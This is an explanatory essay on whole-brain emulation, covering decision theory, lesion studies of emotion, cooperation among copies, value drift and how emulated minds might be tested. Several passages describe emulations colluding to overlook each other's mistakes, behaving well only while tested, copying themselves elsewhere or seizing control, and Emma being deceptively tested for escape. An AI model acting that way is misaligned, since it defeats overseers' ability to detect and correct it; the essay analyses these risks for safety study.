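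Chirimuuta points out that most neuromorphic chips still imitate only the brain's electrical signals, and thinks that matching the brain fully would probably require living cells. A brain grown from cells might run on a few watts, but its owner couldn't back it up, speed it up a thousandfold or load it onto another machine. Analogue chips could have a milder form of this problem, because each one differs slightly from the next and a mind adjusted to one might not work properly on another. Digital computers are designed so that such physical differences don't affect their results, which wastes energy but allows an emulation to be copied exactly.

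## Whether removing emotion and bias would make a mind more rational

An exact copy of a person would repeat that person's mistakes. The emulated accountant might put off a difficult return because it makes her anxious, or trust a client because he is charming. Employers may prefer workers with fewer feelings, as Alexander fears, and engineers might hope that such workers would also reason better. Whether removing emotions and biases would improve reasoning depends on what they contribute to a decision.

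### What decision theory asks of an agent

Decision theory, which economists and philosophers use as the standard of rational choice, requires an agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has intransitive preferences. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a seller can keep charging the person a penny for each swap until their money runs out.

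Most choices also involve uncertainty. Decision theory tells the agent to give each possible outcome x a utility u(x), multiply it by the outcome's probability p(x), and choose the option with the highest total:

expected utility = Σ p(x) × u(x).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. One of those conditions, independence, says that if two gambles have a part in common, that part should not affect which gamble the agent prefers.

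People often violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, they choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of $5 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller.

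Wording can also change people's choices. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second group had the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and 78% chose the gamble.

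Some evidence suggests that losing emotion can remove one of these inconsistencies. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* describes people with a disease that damages the frontal lobes and blunts emotion. Healthy people may choose the certain million because they expect to regret gambling and getting nothing. The patients may not anticipate that regret, which would keep it from making their choices inconsistent. But they also took large risks in a separate task designed to measure regret. An agent can satisfy every condition of decision theory and still lose its savings if it cares too little about losing them or misjudges the odds.

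### Patients who kept their intelligence but chose badly

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotional responses. Damage to it often leaves intelligence intact, so studying people with such damage is the nearest available test of what a mind with weakened emotions would be like.

Surgery damaged this area in a patient known as EVR. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reports that he could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each one to see how busy it was, and still fail to decide. Against the advice of friends and family, he invested all his savings with a man whose company had fired him, and went bankrupt. Yet he performed very well on laboratory tests of reasoning, and his answers to questions about social problems and ethical dilemmas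 were comparable to healthy people's.

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) designed a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to reproduce such failures in the laboratory. Players start with a $2,000 loan of play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in C and D, but some cards also carry a penalty. Every ten cards from A or B cost $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Every ten from C or D cost only $250, for a net gain of $250. The players don't know any of this, and there are too many penalties for them to keep an exact count.

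The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then mostly switched to C and D. EVR and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, and EVR did no better when he repeated the game a day, a month and six months later. In an unpublished version with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the patients were influenced more by the penalties. Bechara and colleagues therefore concluded that the patients were insensitive to what would happen later, rather than simply greedy or indifferent to punishment.

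They suspected that the patients could imagine future outcomes but did not feel them as good or bad. This idea is part of Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, according to which bodily reactions mark some options as attractive or dangerous before a person has reasoned about them. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared how seven patients and 12 healthy people sweated during the game. Both groups reacted after winning or losing, but only the healthy people began to sweat before choosing a card. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to make good choices before they could explain the best strategy, whereas some patients worked out the strategy and still chose badly.

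In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players in more detail and found that they knew much more about the decks than the earlier interviews had shown. Their good choices may therefore have come from conscious knowledge. This weakens the claim about unconscious bodily signals, but it doesn't explain why patients who knew the strategy failed to follow it.

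The order of the cards suggests another explanation. According to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B's only penalty in the first ten cards is a loss of $1,250 on the ninth. A player who chose eight cards from B would have won $800 without a loss, and would then have to abandon the deck that had seemed best. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with ventromedial damage consistently have trouble when a previously good option turns bad. The patients may do poorly in the card game because they are slow to revise what they have learned, even if they care about the future.

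Poor scores on the card game can also have several causes. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists damage to the amygdala, the striatum and other parts of the frontal lobes among them. Bechara and colleagues selected their patients partly because the patients already made bad decisions, so the study could not show how many people with the same damage would do so. EVR's life is good evidence that someone can reason well in conversation and still choose disastrously, but the card game is weaker evidence that missing emotions are the reason.

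### Unstable preferences

Several earlier studies found that people with ventromedial frontal damage were more likely to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, which looks like the pattern that makes a money pump possible. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, suspected that the patients might have changed their minds between choices. They asked 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people to choose between pairs of artworks, pairs of chocolate bars and pairs of gambles. Each category had five items, and participants chose between each of the ten possible pairs 15 times.

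The researchers tested whether every choice could have come from some transitive ranking, even if the ranking changed from one choice to the next. If so, the probabilities of choosing one item over another must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three items. Someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, must choose A over C at least 60% of the time. Only 5% of all possible sets of choice percentages meet these conditions.

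Patients with ventromedial damage did not significantly violate the conditions in any of 39 tests, while healthy people did in five of 60. But the patients chose less consistently from one occasion to the next. In a separate set of choices, where each pair appeared only once, about 10% of the patients' choices were cyclical, compared with 6% for healthy people. The rate was 9% for people with other frontal damage, so the increase may not be specific to damage in the ventromedial area.

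Yu and colleagues conclude that people can be rational without an intact ventromedial cortex, though their preferences will be less stable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to edit emotions, but unstable preferences can still lose a person money. If a man prefers tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, a seller can charge him for two swaps a day, even though his preferences are transitive at the time of each swap. An emulation with unstable preferences might also accept a job and abandon it halfway through.

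### Changed moral judgements

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but five of the six had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The patients read 50 short scenarios and decided whether they would take a proposed action. Twelve healthy people and 12 people with other brain damage did the same.

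The patients gave normal answers to questions without moral content and to dilemmas in which any harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway railway carriage towards one person to save five. They all rejected acts that almost everyone rejects, such as abandoning a baby to avoid looking after it. They differed only on 13 harder dilemmas, in which someone could save several people by directly harming one, for example by smothering a baby. The odds that a patient would approve were about five times as high as for either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the usual moral rules but had no strong emotional reaction to settle conflicts between them.

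These utilitarian answers, which put everyone's total welfare first, are no more rational under decision theory than refusing to kill, because an agent can do either consistently. The patients don't seem to care more about other people's welfare either. Messimeris and colleagues report that people with this damage share less money with strangers, even strangers who are suffering, and return less to someone who has trusted them. So their answers to the dilemmas probably come from a weaker aversion to doing harm. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, reached a similar conclusion about such judgements from brain scans.

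The patients could still be emotional. Koenigs and colleagues note that people with this damage can be irritable, and that in an earlier study they were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, even though this left them with nothing. Later results have been mixed. But the damage evidently doesn't weaken all emotions equally, and someone with less guilt and more anger could be harder to live with than someone with normal levels of both.

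Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect on moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*. These people were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save others, and they showed stronger emotional arousal. An engineer who removed a circuit to save computer memory might therefore change an emulation's moral judgements without directly altering its emotions.

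Evidence from brain lesions applies only by analogy to careful editing of an emulation. A stroke or tumour also destroys cells that have nothing to do with emotion, whereas an engineer could weaken one signal by a few percent, test the result on a copy and undo the change. The studies are also small, and many patients have damage on only one side of the brain, so healthy tissue on the other side may compensate for part of the loss. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that emotion merely interferes with an otherwise rational mind, but it doesn't show that making the accountant slightly less anxious about deadlines would harm her judgement.

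EVR's case suggests how engineers could miss any harm caused by an edit. An edited accountant might answer every question about professional ethics correctly, because she learned the rules before the edit, and then invest her clients' money with a swindler. To detect such harm, the engineers would have to observe what she did over weeks or months with something at stake.

### Biases that save computing

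The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that many biases are side effects of using limited time and mental effort well. In an approach they call resource-rational analysis, the best way to make a decision is the one with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and effort spent thinking. Removing biases may therefore be riskier than it seems, even though few people value being misled by the wording of a question as they might value an emotion.

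Anchoring is an example of a bias that can result from using limited time sensibly. People who estimate an unfamiliar number often start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. If each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, it makes sense to stop early, and the final estimate will still be biased towards the starting number.

Suppose the emulated accountant has to decide whether an expense is deductible. In this example, which uses invented numbers, she earns $10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Each check of the evidence costs 50 cents of computing and has an independent 70% chance of giving the right answer, and she goes with the majority. After costs, she earns an average of $6.50 with one check, $6.34 with three and $2.00 with 15. If an engineer made her check 15 times instead of once to correct her hasty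 judgement, her accuracy would rise from 70% to 95%, but her average earnings after costs would fall by more than two thirds.

The best amount of thinking depends on its cost. If a check cost only 5 cents, the best choice would be 15 checks, which would earn $8.75. The accountant's habits developed in a brain with its own limits on energy and time, so they may not suit an emulation. An emulation on expensive hardware might need even quicker shortcuts than a person does, while one on cheap hardware might do better with fewer. Deleting a shortcut would make sense only if something cheaper or more accurate replaced it.

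Resource-rational analysis can make too many mistakes look sensible if researchers are free to choose how much time and effort they assume thinking takes. It is hard to see what effort the tea drinker saves by paying three pennies for the drink he already had. Some biases may be faults, or may have suited conditions that no longer exist. To edit an emulation well, engineers would have to find out which biases save effort. They could test this by giving copies more time and checking whether the bias shrinks.

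### Emotions as a record of value

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala suggests that the brain stores people's values largely as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to an idea. Emotions would then be part of those values, as well as influencing how people pursue them.

His argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A reward is what the agent gets now, and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. A chess player gets no reward for a strong mid-game position, but the position is valuable because it often leads to a win. An agent that learns such values can choose well without working out every future consequence.

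Affect seems to spread backwards from an outcome to the situations that lead to it, much as value does in a learning program. Someone attacked on a street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there. Someone who fears snakes may begin to dread the zoo, then invitations to the zoo, and then meeting people who might invite her. Affect also changes with the body's needs. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they start to like it when they are short of salt. In one experiment that Sotala cites, a simulated agent with simple emotions learned faster than an ordinary one because its emotions let it judge its progress before it reached the goal.

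If Sotala is right, engineers can't remove the accountant's emotions and keep her values, because her brain represents those values through emotions. Without the emotions, she might still say that honesty is important, but the thought of cheating a client would no longer bother her. Engineers could try to replace the feelings with a list of utilities, but the list would have to cover situations she has never met and change as her needs changed. To write it, they would have to specify her values, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

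Turning down all her feelings by the same proportion could also make her act against her values more often. In decision theory, halving every utility changes nothing, because the options stay in the same order, but a brain's valuations are noisy. Suppose one option is better than another by twice the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. She will choose it about 97.7% of the time. If her feelings are half as strong and the noise stays the same, she will choose it only 84.1% of the time. Her values would be the same on average, but she would act against them about seven times as often. Yu and colleagues traced their patients' unstable choices to extra noise, which has a similar effect.

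Sotala calls his proposal preliminary and identifies several problems with it. Wanting something and liking it depend on different brain processes, so liking can't explain everything that drives behaviour. He focuses on liking because it seems closer to what people care about, whereas wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. His proposal also would not have predicted that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, and it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

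The evidence from these patients only partly supports the proposal. Their weaker guilt went with a weaker aversion to harm, which is consistent with it. But Messimeris and colleagues report that people with ventromedial damage still enjoy winning money, and the transitive choices that Yu and colleagues recorded show that these patients still prefer some things to others. The damage may leave much of their affect intact, or the brain may store some values in another form. Either way, an engineer would need to know where a value is stored before deleting the feeling that accompanies it.

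### Thinking better without deleting anything

An emulation could make better decisions than its original even if engineers left its mind unchanged. Its owner could save a copy just after a good night's sleep and start that copy whenever an important question came up. Shulman expects employers to do this to increase output, but it would also prevent mistakes caused by tiredness. At five times human speed, an emulated accountant would have five hours to think during a client's one-hour lunch, so she would have time for more of the checks that a person in a hurry skips.

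Several copies could also work on the same question. If their errors have a random part with standard deviation σ and a shared bias b, the typical error of the average of N independent answers is

√(b² + σ²/N).

Suppose the accountant underestimates a client's tax bill by $1,000 on average, and her random error has a standard deviation of $2,000. Her typical error is about $2,240. Averaging the answers of 20 copies reduces it to about $1,100, but even a million copies couldn't reduce it below $1,000, because they all share her bias. Copies that start from the same state and read the same papers may share most of their random errors too. To get independent answers, the owner would have to give them different evidence or let them have different experiences first.

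Backups could help with the shared biases. An emulation's owner could ask it the disease question in terms of lives saved, then restore an earlier backup and ask again in terms of deaths. A person would remember the first version. If the two copies disagreed, a third could read both answers and decide what to do, knowing that the wording had made the difference. The accountant would still react to deaths, which may reflect something she values, but she would know when that reaction was affecting her answer.

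The same method could make decisions worse. If an emulation had a 10% chance of approving a dishonest deal each time someone asked, a manager who restarted it 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. The emulation that approved would not know about the refusals, so someone other than the manager would have to keep a record of every run.

Using these methods with 20 copies would also cost $800,000 an hour on current hardware, at $40,000 an hour per emulation, so only very important decisions would justify it. Still, these methods are a more promising way to make an emulation rational than removing emotions, because they don't require anyone to know what each emotion does.

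### One emulation and 19 copies

Copies also raise a question about what rationality requires. Oesterheld imagines making 19 copies of an emulation and having all 20 play a donation game. The players choose at the same time and can't communicate. Suppose each can give up 1 unit to give each of the others 0.5. If everyone donates, each player receives 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 8.5. If nobody donates, everyone gets 0.

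Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses by comparing what each action would cause. If k of the other players pay, a player who pays gets 0.5k − 1, and a player who doesn't gets 0.5k. Paying leaves her 1 unit worse off whatever k is, so she should keep her money according to the theory, but if all twenty copies do this, each gains nothing.

A near-copy might reason differently. The others have the same memories and habits of thought, and they are considering the same question at the same moment. If she decides to pay, they have probably decided to pay as well. Let p be the probability that any one of them makes the same choice as she does. Given that she pays, she expects 9.5p − 1, and given that she doesn't, she expects 9.5(1 − p). Paying comes out ahead when

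9.5(2p − 1) > 1,

which means whenever p is above about 55%. Copies who separated an hour ago would surely match more often than that.

Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning, because under it an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. A defender of causal decision theory can accept the arithmetic and still object that one copy's payment doesn't cause the others to pay. Their choices depend on a past they share with her, which she can't change now. If they are going to pay, she would do even better by keeping her money. The reply is that a copy who finds this argument convincing should expect the other 19 to find it convincing too.

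Philosophers have not settled the dispute. People rarely face such a choice, and even identical twins often differ a great deal by their mid-twenties. Some theorists doubt that a dilemma between exact replicas could be set up at all. Emulations could run one, so Oesterheld expects them to take non-causal theories more seriously. Near-copies would often work together, so those who reasoned their way to cooperation would gain from it. But he thinks such dilemmas would seldom come up in their daily lives, and that the reasoning may not matter much in practice.

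Emulations could reach the same result without giving up causal decision theory. Before being copied, the original could sign a binding agreement that every copy will pay, because she expects all of them to benefit. The copies might also care about one another. If each gave the others' gains more than about 11% of the weight she gave her own, paying would be worthwhile for her even if nobody else paid. If that concern were deleted because it looked like sentiment, the copies would have to rely on contracts or an unresolved philosophical argument to cooperate.

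Cooperation among copies can harm others. If an audit firm used 20 copies of the same accountant to check one another's work, they could all gain by overlooking one another's mistakes, and the reasoning that leads them to pay in the donation game would lead them to do so. The firm would do better to have an emulation of someone else do some of the checking.

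## Whether an emulated person would keep human values

The safety case for emulation depends on a decent person's values surviving both the copying and whatever happens to the copy afterwards. The values can still change, as most people's do between the ages of 20 and 60, and few would call that a failure. The worry is value drift, meaning change that the earlier person would not have endorsed, and an emulation could drift for reasons no biological person has ever faced.

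### Errors in the copy

No scan will be perfect, but systematic errors matter much more than random ones. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 inputs of equal strength, and the modellers get each one wrong by a random 10% or so. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by only about 10%/√10,000, or 0.1%. If the modellers instead misjudge one kind of receptor and make every synapse that uses it 10% too strong, the errors add up. A drug works in much the same way, because it acts on one kind of receptor wherever that receptor occurs. An emulation with systematic errors might therefore behave like someone who is drunk, manic or sedated.

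Large errors in an emulation would at least be obvious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of processing and adjustment, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she still can't do useful work. Nobody would put an emulation in that state in charge of anything. Smaller errors are more dangerous because they could change how an emulated person behaves while leaving her able to work. Brain damage can be that selective. EVR's frontal damage ruined his decisions but not his performance on tests of reasoning.

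Emma is also an average of many brains, so it isn't a copy of any one person's brain. Such an average may not work. If half of a crowd walks round a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average route runs into the pillar. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic too. Nobody could argue that a generic emulation had inherited a trusted person's values, because it wouldn't be a copy of any particular person.

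Other errors could come from machine learning. Where modellers don't know how part of the brain works, they may train a network to do that part's job. Benson-Tilsen warned that this could make an emulation both more capable and less human, partly because a program's usefulness is easier to measure than how humanlike or good it is. He imagined an emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds at a time but slowly diverges because it learns by a method that no brain uses.

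Fly researchers already use training to fill gaps in their models. In two models from 2024 that Benson-Tilsen mentions, Cowley and colleagues fitted some parameters to the flies' overall behaviour, and Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model to perform a task. How closely a human emulation resembles a human would depend largely on which of these methods the modellers use. A component trained to respond as samples of human tissue do should stay close to human in the conditions the samples covered. But if the modellers train it on whatever makes the emulation better at its job, nothing in the training favours the human solution.

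Developers would be most tempted to train for usefulness when building the update rules, because the slow changes by which a brain learns are hard to record. An emulated accountant with an invented update rule might be entirely herself on her first day, but a year later she might have drawn conclusions about her clients that the original never would have drawn from the same experience.

### Values that depend on a body

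Even a perfect model of the brain leaves out the rest of the body. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that the body has goals of its own. By his count, the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight and 0.5% of the cells. Other organs help keep temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, and Miller considers these goals in the sense that a thermostat has a goal. These goals can conflict with what a person wants. A girl with anorexia may be certain that she shouldn't eat today, even though her failing heart rhythm shows that she needs to.

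Miller was mainly discussing how AI systems should treat people, and this part of his argument is only a weak objection to emulation. Someone who injects insulin because her pancreas has failed hasn't lost any values, and is no harder to live with than before.

The more serious possibility is that a brain's own values depend on signals from the body. Hunger, for example, involves hormones such as leptin and ghrelin, and the gut alone has 200 to 600 million neurons. The simulated body in Sandberg and Bostrom's plan could supply these signals, and even 600 million extra neurons would add less than 1% to the brain's 86 billion. But an employer would have little reason to pay for an emulated accountant to feel hungry or tired. She would remember hunger from her biological life, but nobody knows whether the memory would keep her concerned about other people's hunger after a few hundred years without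 feeling it herself.

Miller also points out that an uploaded mind would have a new body, the hardware it ran on. The accountant would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips instead of clean air, crops and drinkable water. People who disagree about everything else can now rely on one another to want clean air, crops and water, but they could not rely on an emulation in the same way, even if the copy of her brain were flawless.

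### Speed, power and isolation

An emulation would live as no person ever has. Benson-Tilsen describes an uploaded human as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity.

Speed alone could isolate an emulated person. At 10,000 times human speed, a friend's three-second pause would seem to last more than eight hours. According to the 2025 proposal for gradual uploading, an emulation running that much faster than everything around it might go insane and turn against its original, though any competent project would probably avoid this. At five times human speed, roughly the limit on current hardware, the same pause would seem to last 15 seconds, which is awkward but bearable. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can interact properly with the rest of society. Other emulations running at the same speed could keep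 the accountant company, but she might then come to see them as her community instead of biological people.

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. The advice to move quickly is harder to follow now, because if purpose-built AI comes first and speeds up chip design, even the first emulations may run very fast.

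Since power and isolation might bring out the worst in someone, developers would have to be careful about whom they emulated first. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice with NASA's selection of the first astronauts. They would advertise around the world for volunteers aged 21 to 65, but exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence. They would also exclude the researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They want candidates who care about the welfare of all people and have little interest in power. The personality tests would be deliberately tedious, to put off anyone who wasn't serious. Finalists would then live with one another and with the research team for as long as the project could afford.

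Months of shared living would probably expose someone who was cruel or quarrelsome. Living together would reveal much less about how a person handles power, because none of the finalists would have any, and anyone who wanted it would have a strong reason to act kindly until the scan. Feygin and colleagues also favour people who are passive and dislike conflict. That preference seems questionable, because an emulation might have to refuse an order from its owner, and people who hate conflict are often bad at refusing.

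### Edits to one's own mind

An emulation might also change itself on purpose, perhaps to think faster or to be less anxious. Salamon said in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, that emulation would probably improve the chances of a good outcome. But she warned that once people start editing brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast". She compared the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part tends to break others.

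Small risks add up over many edits. If each edit has a 99% chance of preserving the accountant's values, and the edits succeed or fail independently, the chance that n edits all preserve them is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 edits, that is about 0.37. To have a 95% chance of keeping her values through 100 edits, she would need each edit to have only about a 1 in 1,950 chance of changing them.

Testing could improve these odds a great deal. A person considering brain surgery can't try it out first, but the accountant could make a copy, edit the copy and see how it behaved. If the result was bad, she could discard the edit and keep her backup. Let d be the proportion of harmful edits that the tests catch, and assume that they never reject a good edit. The chance that an edit she accepts is harmful then falls from 0.01 to

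0.01(1 − d) / (0.99 + 0.01(1 − d)).

If the tests catch 90% of harmful edits, the chance that an accepted edit is harmful is about 0.001, and the chance that her values survive 100 accepted edits rises from 37% without tests to 90%. If the tests catch 99%, it rises to 99%. But she may accept more than 100 edits, and with tests that catch 90%, the chance that her values survive 1,000 is about 36%.

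More testing helps only with damage that the tests can reveal. Ten independent tests that each catch half of all harmful edits would together miss about one in a thousand. But if a tenth of harmful edits do damage that none of the tests can detect, repeating the tests can't catch more than 90% of harmful edits. Such damage might appear only after months, or only in a situation the testers hadn't thought of. An edited copy might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

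Damage can also be gradual. Suppose every edit weakens the accountant's concern for her clients by 1%, too little for any test to detect. After 100 edits she would have only 37% of her original concern, though each version had looked the same as the one before. To catch this, engineers would have to compare every new version with the first backup, not just with the previous version.

They could also restore that backup, show the original accountant how the edited version behaves, and ask whether she would accept becoming like that. This would be very close to a direct test for value drift, and biological people can't do it because they can't consult their earlier selves. The test isn't perfect, since the original might reject a good change merely for being unfamiliar. If the edited version were much cleverer, it might also know how to describe itself in a way she would approve of.

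Backups protect values only while somebody is willing and able to restore them. Restoring one doesn't undo the harm that an edited version has already done, and a version with bad values might have copied itself elsewhere. The wrong people could also control the backups. Salamon notes that "Big Brother" could keep restarting a mind to hold its goals the way he wanted them.

### Whether intact values would be enough

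Even if the accountant's values survived all of this, she might still be dangerous, because before the scan she had always lived among people who could object, sue her or call the police.

In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, one reader feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them, undetected. The reader expected governments to eventually stop defending these emulations, because they could not rise up as citizens who lose their rights can. The proposal's author thought that good regulation could prevent this, but admitted that humanity's record is mixed, since many societies have factory farms as well as laws against animal cruelty. The people who run and supply those farms have normal human values. Another reader pointed out that some preachers have seemed pleased that Hell exists. A flawless emulation of someone who wanted sinners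 to suffer would also want this, and might be able to make it happen.

A varied group of emulations could restrain its worst members, as societies do now. Suppose that each of ten emulated people has a 10% chance of abusing power, independently of the others. If the group can act only when six members agree, the chance that six or more of them are abusers is about one in 7,000, compared with one in ten for a single emulation with the same power. But if any member could seize control before the others reacted, emulating ten people would be far more dangerous than emulating one, because the chance that the group includes at least one abuser is 65%.

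Computer security would therefore matter as much as anyone's character. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, but could destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. Similarly, ten emulations with equal hardware can keep one another in check, but not if one of them steals the other nine's hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and open-source software because they saw some reason to think people could keep the computers secure. If people couldn't, openness might make things worse.

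The members also have to differ enough that they don't all go wrong together. Ten copies of the accountant would have the same weaknesses, so their combined risk would be close to one in ten again. Ten different people might share a fault if the same team scanned them by the same flawed method. Feygin and colleagues would like to emulate several people from different cultures, partly because biological people may more readily accept an emulation that resembles them. They would also prefer to emulate a team of AI safety researchers together, in case one of them went rogue. Doing both well would be hard, since researchers with similar training may overlook the same dangers.

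A varied group of emulated people could still agree on something that was bad for everyone outside it. The members might have very different religions and politics but all want more electricity for data centres. Biological people would need some power over the group, such as the ability to limit its hardware.

### How to tell whether values had survived

Researchers would have to start collecting evidence before the scan, since the scan would probably destroy the original brain. They could spend months recording what the accountant did when honesty was against her interests. They would also need to know how much her choices varied from week to week. If the emulation's choices differed from hers by no more than that, it would be good evidence that her values had survived.

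The evidence would be stronger if it came from situations the modellers hadn't used to build the emulation, because almost any program can match the data it was fitted to. The accountant's friends could also read anonymized decisions from ten emulations and try to identify hers. If they couldn't, the emulation might still have ordinary human values, but there would be no reason to think it had the particular values that made people trust her.

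Researchers could test emulation on animals first. They might train one mouse to fear a sound and another to expect food after the same sound, then emulate both. Each emulation should react as its original did. Success would be very weak evidence that emulation preserves human kindness, but a method that failed to reproduce the difference between the mice would not be ready for people.

Looking inside the emulation would also help. If its activity during a difficult choice resembled recordings from the accountant's own brain, the emulation would be more likely to choose as she would in a new situation. If it produced her answers by a different process, it might stop matching her as soon as the questions changed.

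The emulated person's later behaviour would matter most. After a year of learning, she should still treat people who can't reward or punish her as the original person did, and she should behave the same way when she thinks nobody is watching. Supervisors could give her more responsibility gradually, checking at each step that she accepts limits and gives up powers when asked.

If an emulation refuses every bribe in n independent tests, its true rate of accepting bribes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 refusals, the rate could still be 1%. That might be tolerable in one accountant, but if a firm ran a million copies and someone offered each of them a bribe, 10,000 might accept. To show that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need three million refusals. At $8,000 per hour of the emulation's experience, hour-long tests would cost $24 billion.

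### What the tests might do to an emulation

Bradley and Saad use Emma to show what such testing could be like for the emulation. Once she can think coherently, the company secretly places her in virtual worlds that set her interests against humanity's. It often convinces her that she has escaped into the real world, then gives her what look like chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It causes her stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

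Some of the company's deception is meant to reveal how Emma would behave after her release. A prisoner may follow the rules only to get out sooner, and an emulation that knows it is being tested may do the same, so the company has to make Emma believe that it has already released her.

Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma has moral standing, her makers wrong her in at least ten ways. They create her for their own purposes, destroy many versions of her, and make her suffer. They deceive her, brainwash her, watch her constantly and confine her. They also exploit her labour, stunt her abilities and give her no say in the rules she lives under. Because her mind is so unusual, she may suffer other harms that no human can imagine. In their view, a non-negligible chance that she has interests of her own is enough to require moral consideration, even without proof that she is conscious.

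The company might answer that Emma's life is good on balance. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Giving pleasure to later versions of Emma also does nothing for the deleted ones. The company could save those versions as backups, but it would then have even more minds to look after and would have to decide what to do with them. It can't easily get Emma's informed consent, because it has to keep her ignorant of the tests and its own engineers shaped her mind. It could also say that a less scrupulous rival will win if it slows down, but every rival could say that, and they would all speed up.

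Bradley and Saad don't claim that nobody could make an emulation both safely and ethically. They think developers should wait until they know how.

Their argument is less damaging to the plan of copying a trusted volunteer. The company has to shape Emma's values because she starts without any coherent ones. The accountant's emulation would start with the accountant's values, so engineers would have much less reason to brainwash it. Before the scan, the accountant could also agree to tests that included some deception, as volunteers in psychology experiments do, and the emulation would remember agreeing. But it might change its mind once it faced the tests. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a contract binds an emulation if only the original person signed it. Even with consent, researchers would still have to watch the emulation, confine it and discard some copies, because they would need to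 find copying errors and bad edits.

Sandberg had raised similar problems a decade earlier in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of emulated animals. According to BioEdge, this means people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, and treat it accordingly. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary from the journal's publisher, lists questions he considered, including what it means to "kill" one version of an emulation while others keep running.

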